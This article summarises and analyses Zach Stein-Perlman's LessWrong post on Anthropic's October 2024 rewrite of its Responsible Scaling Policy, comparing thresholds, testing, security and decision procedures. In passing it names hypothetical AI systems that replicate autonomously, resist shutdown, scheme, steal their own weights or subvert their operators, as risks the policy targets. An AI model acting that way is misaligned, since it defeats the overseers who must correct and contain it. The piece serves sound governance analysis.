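# Zach Stein-Perlman's "Anthropic rewrote its RSP" (October 2024)

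## The 2023 policy and the author who tracked it

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* is a post on the forum LessWrong by Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI strategy and governance. He published it on 15 October 2024, the day Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is Anthropic's voluntary, public set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release without stronger protections.

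Under the heading "Initial reactions", Stein-Perlman quotes passages from the new policy, sometimes alongside the matching passage from the old one, and follows each with a few sentences of judgement. Several of his judgements are favourable. He liked that Anthropic had shared its non-binding plans for future safeguards, and he welcomed a concrete promise about how testers would prepare a model before judging it. But he found the new testing schedule weaker than the old one and the outside checks thin, and he complained that the procedure for big decisions "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide" (the RSO, or Responsible Scaling Officer, is the executive in charge of carrying out the policy). He also accused Anthropic of misdescribing one of its own danger thresholds, but withdrew the charge after replies in the comments and kept the mistaken text in a footnote with a "mea culpa".

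Much of this turns on a comparison with the older document.

### Version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) put the first version into effect on 19 September 2023. It credited the general idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group, later renamed METR, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The idea spread, and twelve AI developers have a policy of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

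Version 1.0 dealt only with catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples of this scale were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A footnote excluded "broader societal processes" in which AI plays an indirect part, and Anthropic left bias and misinformation to other work. Anthropic saw two general sources of catastrophe. People might misuse a model, for instance to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. A model might also act on its own, gaining resources and copying itself without human help, an ability known as autonomous replication (ARA).

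Anthropic set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to sort models by danger, loosely modelling them on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for pathogens. Each higher level adds stricter protections to those required at the levels below it.

| Level | What the model can do | Protections for training and storing it | Protections for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic: a language model from 2018, a chess program | None | None |
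| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as bioweapons information that no search engine gives but that is too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, published model descriptions |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomous abilities | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat, and states only at significant expense | Automatic detection of misuse; expert attempts to get dangerous help out of the model |
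| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It offered only guesses about what would count as ASL-4, such as a model that could replicate in the real world and resist shutdown, and promised a proper definition before it trained any ASL-3 model. It measured added risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, so it could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

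The table's last two columns separate deployment risks from containment risks. Deployment risks come from people using a model, whether customers or staff. Containment risks come from having the model, since someone may steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or it may escape during internal use. The deployment measures governed release, while the containment measures governed whether Anthropic could start or continue training a model, so the company might have to stop well before it had a product to sell.

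In the best-known promise of version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deploying new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

To know when to pause, the company needed a warning threshold that a model would reach before it became dangerous. It measured the gap between the two in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds methods that get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute quadruples. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase and to set the threshold about sixfold below the level of real concern. A model that fell just short of the threshold in one test would grow at most fourfold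 by the next, so the next test should catch it while it was still a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. Stein-Perlman noted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that nobody observes effective compute directly; developers infer it from performance on benchmarks, and the result is noisy.

The scheme also depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability in a test. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to answer, and a thief could cheaply train the refusals away. Anthropic therefore counted a model as ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous thing after extra training costing less than 1% of the original training. Estimates of how much a test has missed are largely guesswork. A reader commenting on Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) quoted company teams' estimate of a roughly 30%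 chance that three more months of elicitation work, with no further pretraining, would carry a current model past their early-warning threshold for autonomous replication. An employee who had contributed to the estimate warned readers not to put much confidence in it.

If the alarm sounded and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not, it would stop training and investigate. What followed depended on the finding:

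- The test had been too cautious and the model was not close to dangerous. Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
- The model was close to the next level. Training would wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- The model had already passed the next level. Staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

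The first of these outcomes left Anthropic some discretion, because the company itself judged whether its test had been too cautious. New tests, however, had to go through the procedure for changing the policy.

Under this procedure, the board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management, but the Trust had no veto. Anthropic also had to write a change into the public document before acting on it. It expected most changes to be small. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in which Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially. It would do so in consultation with governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible.

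Most of version 1.0 consists of if-then commitments, promises to take a stated measure if a stated test result or ability appears. In *AI companies' commitments*, a post from his tracking project, Stein-Perlman wrote that he liked this form because people disagree about how dangerous AI will be, and a company that doubts the danger can still promise what it will do if the warning signs appear. For measures that are costly and do little good when one company acts alone, he proposed a second kind of promise, in which the company commits to act once it has assurance that all its frontier rivals will too, and explains what would count as assurance. In either kind, the "if" may be so vague that nobody can tell whether it has happened, or the "then" so vague that almost any response would satisfy it.

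### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched the project, AI Lab Watch, on 30 April 2024. He wrote in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that he had collected actions leading AI companies could take to improve safety and evaluated some of the companies against the list. The project had no funding, legal form or institution behind it, and he described it as "just me". He had originally hoped to attract public attention, but in a reply under the post he admitted that he had realised weeks earlier this would not happen, and had launched largely to get feedback on whether to continue.

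He carried on and later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. The version displayed on AI Lab Watch (2025) in July 2025 graded seven companies in seven categories. The weights were 27% for risk assessment, 21% for preventing scheming (a model faking good behaviour to gain power), 14% for safety research, 12% each for misuse prevention and preparation for extreme security, 8% for sharing risk information and 6% for planning. Stein-Perlman based these weights, which he called "largely judgment calls", on how important he thought each category was for safety at the time and how much the available criteria could reveal about it.

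Anthropic came first with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. The other four scored 5% or less. After weighting, Anthropic's 68% for safety research and 44% for risk assessment supplied about 21 of its 27 points. It scored only 3% for preparing to protect its models against the most capable attackers and 3% for preventing scheming, two of the problems that Stein-Perlman considered serious.

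Stein-Perlman did not trust the totals much. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the rebuilt version, he wrote that he mostly saw it as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

AI Lab Watch has since stopped, but other groups still assess AI companies' safety practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and observed that new legislation increasingly treats such frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies letter grades in six domains, and Anthropic again has the highest overall grade.

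Someone tracking AI companies from outside has to rely on what they publish and sometimes on what they leave out. For example, Anthropic reported that a British government institute had tested *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 Anthropic model, before its release. In a forum post on the release, the author concluded that the institute had probably received only the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. That may well be right, but it is a guess that Anthropic could have made unnecessary by stating what access it gave.

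Loose wording causes the same trouble. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman agreed with another reader about what Anthropic surely meant by a clause on the timing of tests. He still objected to the wording because it made it "harder for me to say 'Anthropic has clearly committed to X'" when comparing companies. Someone whose job is to compare companies' promises cannot give credit for intentions, or at least not evenly, since every company would claim the same benefit of the doubt.

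Publishing more also has drawbacks, which came up in the comments on Anthropic's *Reflections*. A commenter asked for details of the company's system for reporting breaches of the policy, since a firm could announce such a system and have only a weak or fake one. An Anthropic employee replied that a published document proves little about whether staff use the system, and that releasing internal papers takes time and invites hostile misreading. The commenter largely conceded, and suggested as a compromise that the company show the policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion of it. That would help only if people read the opinion. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post about the promises companies made at an international summit in 2024, complained that people paid almost no attention to what RSP-like documents contained or whether companies were following them.

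### The LeCun test

Stein-Perlman took his main standard for judging the wording from Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic. Bowman had published *The Checklist* (2024) on 3 September, six weeks before the new policy. It gave his personal view of what the company would have to get right, and he stressed that nothing in it bound Anthropic. In one item, he imagined another leading AI developer adopting a copy of Anthropic's RSP as binding policy and putting someone in charge of it who thinks that worries about advanced AI are "mostly bullshit". If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a "very visible and accountable way". Bowman called this the LeCun test, evidently after Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk from AI. He compared it to ordinary security standards,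 which give some real protection even to a firm that follows them without expecting a cyberattack.

In version 1.0, the paragraph on using ASL-3 models inside the company has one clause that passes the test and one that fails it. Anthropic promised to keep a log of all the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. A manager who found the whole exercise silly could still follow that rule, and an auditor could count the days. Anthropic also promised that staff would treat alarms "seriously" and respond "promptly". The same manager could glance at each alarm, dismiss it within the hour and sincerely believe that this was compliance, and an auditor could not easily show otherwise. A clause can pass the test and still do little good by itself, since a log offers no protection if nobody reads it.

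In *The Checklist*, Bowman warned that a policy that is too vague builds little trust, while one that is too detailed too early may commit the company to "needless costly busywork" on the wrong problems. He did not expect anyone to be able to list the right tests for ASL-4 in advance, so Anthropic would instead promise to produce a safety case, a report that gives evidence that a system is safe under stated circumstances. After its first months under version 1.0, Anthropic had similarly admitted that the policy was ambiguous in places and that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last.

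Stein-Perlman accepted the difficulty and had expected the new policy to move towards safety cases. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he objected that such a policy cannot also pass the LeCun test, or constrain Anthropic much, unless someone independent judges the safety case. He was criticizing the text more than the people, and wrote in the comments that he expected Anthropic itself to be "quite non-LeCun-y".

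## October 2024: when a model counts as dangerous and how often it is tested

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) keeps the company's central promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, but changes most of the rules for determining whether a model is dangerous. It also clarifies the terminology. "ASL" had meant both a set of protections and the models that needed them, and now means only the protections. A "capability threshold" is a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger protections, and those protections are the "required safeguards".

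| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | At every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | At a fourfold rise, or after 6 months of improvements in fine-tuning and tools |
| Autonomy | Passing 50% of replication tasks triggers ASL-3 | Similar tasks are a checkpoint; the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research triggers at least ASL-3 security |
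| Biological and similar weapons | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | Significant help to people with basic scientific training |
| Cyberattacks | Included in the misuse risks above | No threshold yet; further study |
| Form of the evidence | Tests with pass marks set in advance | A written case that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| Safety margin | Sixfold in effective compute | Informal forecasts |
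| Elicitation effort | Techniques costing up to 1% of training | Whatever a realistic attacker could manage |

### Test timing

Anthropic now tests in two stages. Staff first make a preliminary assessment of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that was fully tested. A model qualifies if automated tests in risky domains show a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting and tools have built up. Anthropic uses calendar time for the second condition because it has no direct measure of such improvements. A model that meets either condition needs a comprehensive assessment, and the RSO may order one for a model that meets neither. The assessment and the decision that follows should "ideally" take about a month.

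Anthropic explained in the changelog that the three-month interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for now, but he objected to the word "routinely", Anthropic's only description of how often the preliminary checks would happen. He wanted a plain promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

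Evan Hubinger, who works on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and took part in the rewrite, replied that this was contradictory. As he read it, Stein-Perlman had described a six-month rule and then asked for one. Stein-Perlman answered with a counterexample. If "routinely" means at least once every two months, staff might check at five and a half months, find that six months have not yet passed, and check again at seven and a half. If the comprehensive assessment began then and took a month, the results would arrive eight and a half months after the last ones. He invited Hubinger to state the six-month promise outright.

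Another commenter thought the change was meant to set when testing starts rather than when it ends. The old rule implied that each round must finish within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. The commenter found the new approach very reasonable, but agreed that it does not guarantee an assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman was right about the text, though he was not very worried that Anthropic would test too rarely.

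He was more worried about later, when models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster. A model that falls just short of a fourfold increase, five months after the last full round of tests, can be released without a comprehensive assessment. He argued that people should by then be uncomfortable relying on recent tests of an earlier model. But he also recognized that testing the final model before every release is costly, delays the release and gives companies a reason to rush the tests. In version 1.0, Anthropic had suggested that higher levels might require testing at every twofold increase. In version 2.0, it left such tightening to the RSO, who may limit further training to less than a fourfold increase when a model is just below a threshold.

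### Capability thresholds

The old autonomy tasks would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that would spread copies of a language-model agent across badly protected computers. Passing half the tasks was enough to trigger ASL-3. Under version 2.0, a model that can do a wide range of software engineering tasks of this length has reached only a checkpoint. Anthropic will then test for more advanced abilities and work out the required safeguards in more detail. By that time it "aims" to have met, or be close to meeting, the ASL-3 security standard.

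In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the old trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities needed ASL-3 protections. Version 1.0 gives this some support, because Anthropic had said there that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past simple security measures meant to stop it from stealing its own weights.

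The new threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) is much higher. A model reaches it if it can either do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. A commenter under the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* asked why the company had replaced an ability that was already concerning with one that seemed potentially catastrophic. SaferAI criticized the new policy as weaker, and Stein-Perlman agreed with respect to this threshold.

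The comparison with version 1.0 supports them. One of Anthropic's early guesses about ASL-4 was a model whose weights would massively boost a malicious AI development programme. A similar ability now calls for ASL-3 security "at minimum", though Anthropic said it expected to require more, including protection against theft by states. Anthropic also treats the checkpoint as a screening test, on the assumption that a model that has not reached it cannot have reached the AI R&D threshold. The company therefore still tests for roughly the old level of ability, but it is no longer obliged to apply ASL-3 protections when a model reaches that level.

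Stein-Perlman also complained that, apart from briefly mentioning autonomous replication, the new policy had nothing on scheming or on models that steal their own weights. This is slightly too strong. Anthropic wrote that it expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about models pursuing misaligned goals once they reached the AI R&D threshold. It also named AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals as a possible future risk, though it attached no test to either statement.

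Stein-Perlman was less troubled by the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To apply it, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise. He did not think this threshold was really weaker than before, except that it might leave out attackers who already have moderate skills.

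### The 1,000x calculation

Anthropic put a number on "dramatic acceleration". It would count as dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew in one year by as much as it had grown in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The company estimated the average year by multiplying three factors:

- 4.2 for growth in the computing power used for training
- 2.8 for better algorithms
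- 3 for improvements made after the main training, which it called an "informal estimate"

The product is about 35. Two such years give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

In a footnote, Stein-Perlman pointed out that this requires more than a doubling of research progress. AI researchers may find better algorithms quickly, but that alone does not supply more chips. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate of 4.2 times a year, the other two factors must provide all the acceleration.

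Logarithms show by how much, because they turn multiplied growth factors into sums. The natural logarithm of 4.2 is 1.435. The other two factors multiply to 8.4, whose logarithm is 2.128. An average year is therefore worth 1.435 + 2.128 = 3.563, and two years' progress is worth 7.127. With computing power still contributing 1.435, the rest must contribute 5.692, and

5.692 / 2.128 ≈ 2.7.

Progress from algorithms and post-training would have to run about 2.7 times as fast as before. In ordinary numbers, these gains would have to rise from 8.4-fold to almost 300-fold a year. (Taking Anthropic's rounded figure of 1,000 instead of the exact square lowers the 2.7 to about 2.6.)

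The threshold also depends heavily on its inputs. Stein-Perlman suspected that the factor of 3 for post-training was too high. If it were 2, an average year would bring about 24-fold growth and the threshold would fall to roughly 550-fold. He added that if progress is speeding up, the pace will already be faster by the time anyone observes a year of thousandfold growth. Anthropic's wording partly meets this objection because it counts projected increases as well as observed ones, but this helps only if someone makes the projection. The company has since reworded the threshold more than once.

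### From pass marks to a written case

Version 1.0 contained fairly exact instructions for the autonomy test. Anthropic set a budget of about $1,000 for each attempt at a task, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Under version 2.0, staff instead have to argue that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, even allowing for unsurprising improvements in widely available techniques. They have to do four things:

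- **Threats:** make a compelling case that they have mapped the likeliest and most serious ways in which the model could cause harm, and have left out no substantial one.
- **Tests:** provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a failure is not the fault of the test.
- **Elicitation:** show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results out of the model.
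- **Forecasts:** estimate informally how much the results might improve before the next round.

If Anthropic cannot make the case that a model is below the threshold, it will act as though the model has passed it. This is a strength of the new method because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the weaker protections. Anthropic acknowledged that it might have to apply ASL-3 protections for a substantial period to models that have not been shown to be close to a threshold, because it cannot rule out the danger.

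Anthropic said it made the change because tests written in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. As for the sixfold margin, it wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a margin it needed.

The commenter who objected to the AI R&D threshold also disliked this change, because employees would now design the tests as they went along and the red lines would become more ambiguous. That description is fair, but version 1.0 was less exact than it looked. Stein-Perlman made this point in reply to a similar complaint from SaferAI, noting that Anthropic had offered the autonomy tasks largely as illustrations. The sixfold margin also constrained little if nobody could measure it. Losing the 1% rule matters more, because an auditor could have compared what Anthropic spent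 on elicitation with what it spent on training. It is harder to judge whether a case is "compelling", especially when the chief executive and the RSO are the ones who must be convinced.

One new detail, about fine-tuning, does pass the LeCun test. Anthropic promised that before testing a model it would, at minimum, fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Stein-Perlman wrote that he appreciated "details like this".

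### The first compliance review

Together with the new policy, Anthropic published the results of its first review of how well it had followed the old one. In Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company said it had found a small number of lapses, all of which posed minimal risk. Anthropic described four of them on its page of policy updates:

- It completed its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Staff used the time to improve their elicitation.
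- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step).
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

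Nobody in the discussion treated the three days as important. The missing techniques matter more, because a test that fails to bring out a model's ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic wrote that "we believe the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low", but Stein-Perlman did not believe this. He quoted the company's earlier evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, its most capable model in early 2024. Anthropic's own testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities". They did not think the model had crossed any warning threshold, but they listed several ways it might have done so without their noticing.

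Hubinger offered a more precise version, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the model was far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push it over them. Stein-Perlman had said in the post that he also thought this risk was low. Hubinger's correction amounts to conceding that the published sentence was wrong. The sentence was still on Anthropic's page in May 2026.

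Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) provides some evidence of the distance Hubinger had in mind. Opus failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks. That alone does not show a wide margin, since failing only two would have set off the alarm, but the details are more reassuring. The model passed a simplified version of one task, in which it did not have to register a web domain. In another, it fine-tuned a small model but could not debug the training of the full-sized one. It did not achieve even these partial successes reliably.

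The margin has to be wide because elicitation can change a score greatly. According to the later post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to give the model several attempts.

Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It addressed three of the four lapses by making its rules more flexible, as it lengthened the testing interval, stopped fixing its tasks in advance and dropped the sixfold margin. It promised more work only on the fourth lapse, the missing techniques, saying it would track such gaps systematically.

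### The yellow line

There was already a dispute about the autonomy tasks that Anthropic replaced. Anthropic's testers used "red line" for a dangerous ability and "yellow line" for the test score past which they could no longer rule that ability out. In the report on Claude 3 Opus, they called a 50% score on the five autonomy tasks a yellow line. Stein-Perlman thought that version 1.0 of the RSP made this score the ASL-3 threshold itself, and that Anthropic was treating a binding rule as a warning.

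He had set out the charge before the new policy appeared, in a note titled *My reading of Anthropic’s ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted*. He wrote that the old threshold was quite plausibly too low, but that if so, Anthropic should raise it officially. He complained that Anthropic had implied it might not respond as the policy required if a model reached the threshold score. No model had reached it, so he did not accuse the company of breaking the rule. In the October post he went further, writing that he would call Anthropic's account a lie, except that the staff he had explained the problem to seemed "to genuinely not understand it".

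Hubinger called this a difference in terminology. The yellow line was the point at which the next level's protections should begin, and Anthropic placed it below the red line on purpose. He admitted the term was confusing. Stein-Perlman was not persuaded at first, because he saw nothing in version 1.0 that let Anthropic use its judgement once a model had scored 50%.

Another commenter then checked the texts and concluded that Hubinger was "basically right". The main part of version 1.0 defined the ASL-3 ability as a 50% success rate on the tasks in an appendix, but the appendix described its five tasks as examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change. On this reading, the red line was a 50% score on tasks of that kind and difficulty in general, the yellow line was a 50% score on five particular ones, and Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy.

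Stein-Perlman replied "Mea culpa. Sorry. Thanks." and later said he thought he had corrected the claim everywhere he had made it publicly. The note now has a correction, dated 15 October, in which he says that the policy was ambiguous and did not commit Anthropic to what he had thought. He adds that another part of version 1.0 counts against his reading. In the appendix, Anthropic wrote that it chose a "conservative 50% threshold" to provide the safety margin, which means the score was a warning from the start. Anthropic also called it a "warning indicator" in the *Claude 3 Model Card* in March 2024. Still, Anthropic had used the same 50% as a definition in one place and as an early warning in another, and a careful reader could easily take the definition literally.

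The commenter who settled the dispute had a criticism of his or her own, which the retraction does not touch. If the five tasks are a fair sample of the whole class, they make a poor yellow line, because a score on five tasks says little about which side of the red line a model is on. Suppose that a model can pass a share p of all such tasks and that Anthropic picks five at random. To reach 50% the model must pass at least three. The chance that it passes exactly k of them is

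C(5, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(5 − k),

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of five. Adding up the chances for three, four and five passes gives the middle column below. The last column gives the chance of passing at least 25 tasks out of 50.

| Share of all such tasks the model can pass | Chance of an alarm with 5 tasks | Chance of an alarm with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |
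| 40% | 32% | 10% |
| 60% | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A model that can do 60% of the tasks is past the red line, but the five-task test misses it about one time in three. A proper yellow line should almost never miss such a model, even if that means many false alarms.

The commenter suggested that the rule about attempts might supply the missing caution. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. If a model succeeds on any single try with probability s, it passes the task with probability 1 − (1 − s)^10. A model with s = 0.1 therefore has a 65% chance of passing each task and a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, enough to set off the alarm. With only one try per task, the chance of passing at least three would be below 1%.

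This makes the test very cautious if the real worry is a model that can do such tasks reliably. It adds no caution if the red line uses the same one-in-ten rule, because the rule then lowers both lines. The caution also depends on making all ten attempts. Anthropic sometimes made fewer with Claude 3 Opus, when the model kept failing to make meaningful progress or when Anthropic judged further trials unnecessary.

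## October 2024: safeguards, decisions and outside checks

The required safeguards apply once a model reaches a capability threshold, or if Anthropic cannot show that the model is safely below one. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined these safeguards largely by listing measures it would take, whereas in version 2.0 it lists what its staff must show about whatever measures they choose. Anthropic said this would let it adapt the safeguards as it learned more about the risks and possible defences.

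### Deployment

Under version 1.0, Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts had tried to get catastrophic help from it (red-teaming) and failed. Anthropic expected the red-teaming to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. The tests had to cover every form of access, including any fine-tuning service. Anthropic also promised to keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and to fix dangerous weaknesses promptly. Its example of "promptly" was within half the time someone would realistically need to cause a catastrophe using the weakness, so five days if an attack would take ten.

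Under version 2.0, staff must make the case that the company's defences are robust to persistent misuse. They must map the threats, build several layers of defence, and show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. They must also show that they would catch and repair any breach in time, and say in advance what evidence would indicate that the risk is still acceptable. Anthropic deliberately did not specify the hours, level of access or pass mark for red-teaming. It argued that a sensible pass mark depends on the other defences, such as how fast staff can respond to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training).

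That is a fair argument, but the policy lost some of its few checkable rules. Anthropic replaced the 30-day rule with a mention of "any necessary retention of logs", given only as an example of what staff might do. It had also promised to monitor its own use of ASL-3 models for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions", but the new deployment standard covers only misuse by people. The red-teaming criterion now measures danger "relative to other available tools". Anthropic had excluded other companies' language models from its 2023 baseline, but it does not say whether they count as available tools under the new criterion.

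Stein-Perlman thought the move to broader criteria was reasonable but failed the LeCun test. He concluded in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the procedure for judging the case had become "super important".

He really liked that Anthropic had published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards, which it labelled non-binding. The deployment plan had four layers:

- Access controls, with adjusted safeguards for partners that Anthropic has vetted.
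- Classifiers, which are models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content as they appear.
- Slower checks afterwards. A cheap model such as Claude 3 Haiku might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- Rapid response to jailbreaks, including retraining the classifiers.

Stein-Perlman thought a company that will not commit to specific measures should at least share its plans, and Anthropic's plans tentatively looked good to him. Outsiders can compare such plans with what the company later builds, although Anthropic could drop a planned layer without breaking a promise.

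### Security

A reader of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* doubted that Anthropic would stick to its original ASL-3 security commitments and asked whether those commitments had changed, which they had, a good deal.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights; states cannot do so "without significant expense" | The weights are "highly protected" against most attackers |
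| Attackers excluded | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | About ten such groups, states that target Anthropic specifically, and employees working for a highly sophisticated state |
| Measures | A list, including no direct downloads of weights, limits on queries per login, sweeps of the premises and decoys for intruders | Broad categories such as access controls and monitoring, with examples of what Anthropic expects to include |
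| Resources | "Funding for substantial capacity" | Roughly 5–10% of employees |
| Checks | A dedicated team that attacks the company's own defences | Plans for audits, which Anthropic expects to include independent reviews and attack tests |

Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic had abandoned various specifics and that the new text was closer to "talking about security themes" than to an if-then commitment. (Anthropic had itself used the word "themes" in 2023, when it introduced its list with "We commit to the following security themes".) He also noted that the one new number, a range, required little of Anthropic. The company had said in May 2024 that around 8% of its employees already worked in security-related areas, which is within that range.

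Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed that specifics had been lost. But he found the new standard much more specific about whom Anthropic must defend against, how it should model the threats and how it should check its defences, which he considered the most important parts. He thought it still failed the LeCun test because its guidance on auditing was too imprecise. Stein-Perlman changed his mind and wrote that nobody knows yet which measures will be best to focus on, so tying a company to particular ones would waste resources. He now thought broader commitments were better, though strong versions of them require outside auditing.

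Greenblatt's argument is good, because a list of measures goes out of date and a description of the attacker gives testers something to test against. The clearer description also shows that Anthropic retreated from its 2023 promise that even a state would have to spend heavily to steal an ASL-3 model. A state that targets Anthropic in particular is now out of scope. Anthropic justified this by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not much increase such attackers' ability to do harm. This makes sense for weapons that some states can already build, but less for a model that speeds up AI research, for which Anthropic did expect to require protection against states. In 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders.

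Much of the old list is still in the non-binding plan. Anthropic described 17 security controls there, including decoy model weights, sweeps of the premises, a limit to approved software on staff computers, and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights. It also planned to restrict which employees can see its training techniques, as it had committed to do in version 1.0.

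In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented after RAND, a research organisation, released a report on securing model weights. RAND released it in late May 2024, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic's list never appeared. In the October plan, the closest thing to such a list, Anthropic said only that "many" of the controls were already in place, without identifying them.

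Stein-Perlman also noted that Anthropic had narrowed "containment" to "security", which covers theft and tampering by people but not escape by the model itself. He added that this hardly mattered at ASL-3, and version 1.0 supports this. The change matters more for later levels, since Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 aimed to make theft prohibitively costly for a state even if many employees "and the model itself" helped.

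### Who decides

Under version 2.0, staff write a capability report if they think a model is far enough below a threshold, or a safeguards report if they think the protections are good enough. The chief executive and the RSO then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination". Before going ahead, they must share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the LTBT, but they don't need either body's approval. In October 2024 the two decision-makers were Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, both co-founders.

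Six weeks earlier, Bowman had written in *The Checklist* that the board's members were "ultimately responsible for signing off on high-stakes decisions", such as the release of new frontier models. The new policy does not include this sign-off.

A reader of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* asked why the board or the Trust did not decide, since both are more independent, and guessed that Anthropic thought the Trust would know too little or move too slowly. The reader suggested giving the RSO something like a three-year contract that the company could not renew or terminate. The RSO's other duties strengthen the case for some such protection, because the RSO also helps propose policy changes, interprets the policy where it is ambiguous and receives reports of breaches. However, staff can take complaints about the RSO to the board.

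The commenter who objected to the AI R&D threshold also made the sharpest criticism of this procedure, in the thread under Anthropic's own announcement. They wrote that the trigger for stronger protections now depended on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan, and that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Another commenter replied that this misread the policy, because the two executives receive a report that already argues that the model is below the threshold and can only approve or reject it. On this reading, they cannot declare a dangerous model safe against the view of the staff who tested it. The second commenter added that version 1.0 had not fully specified its tests either.

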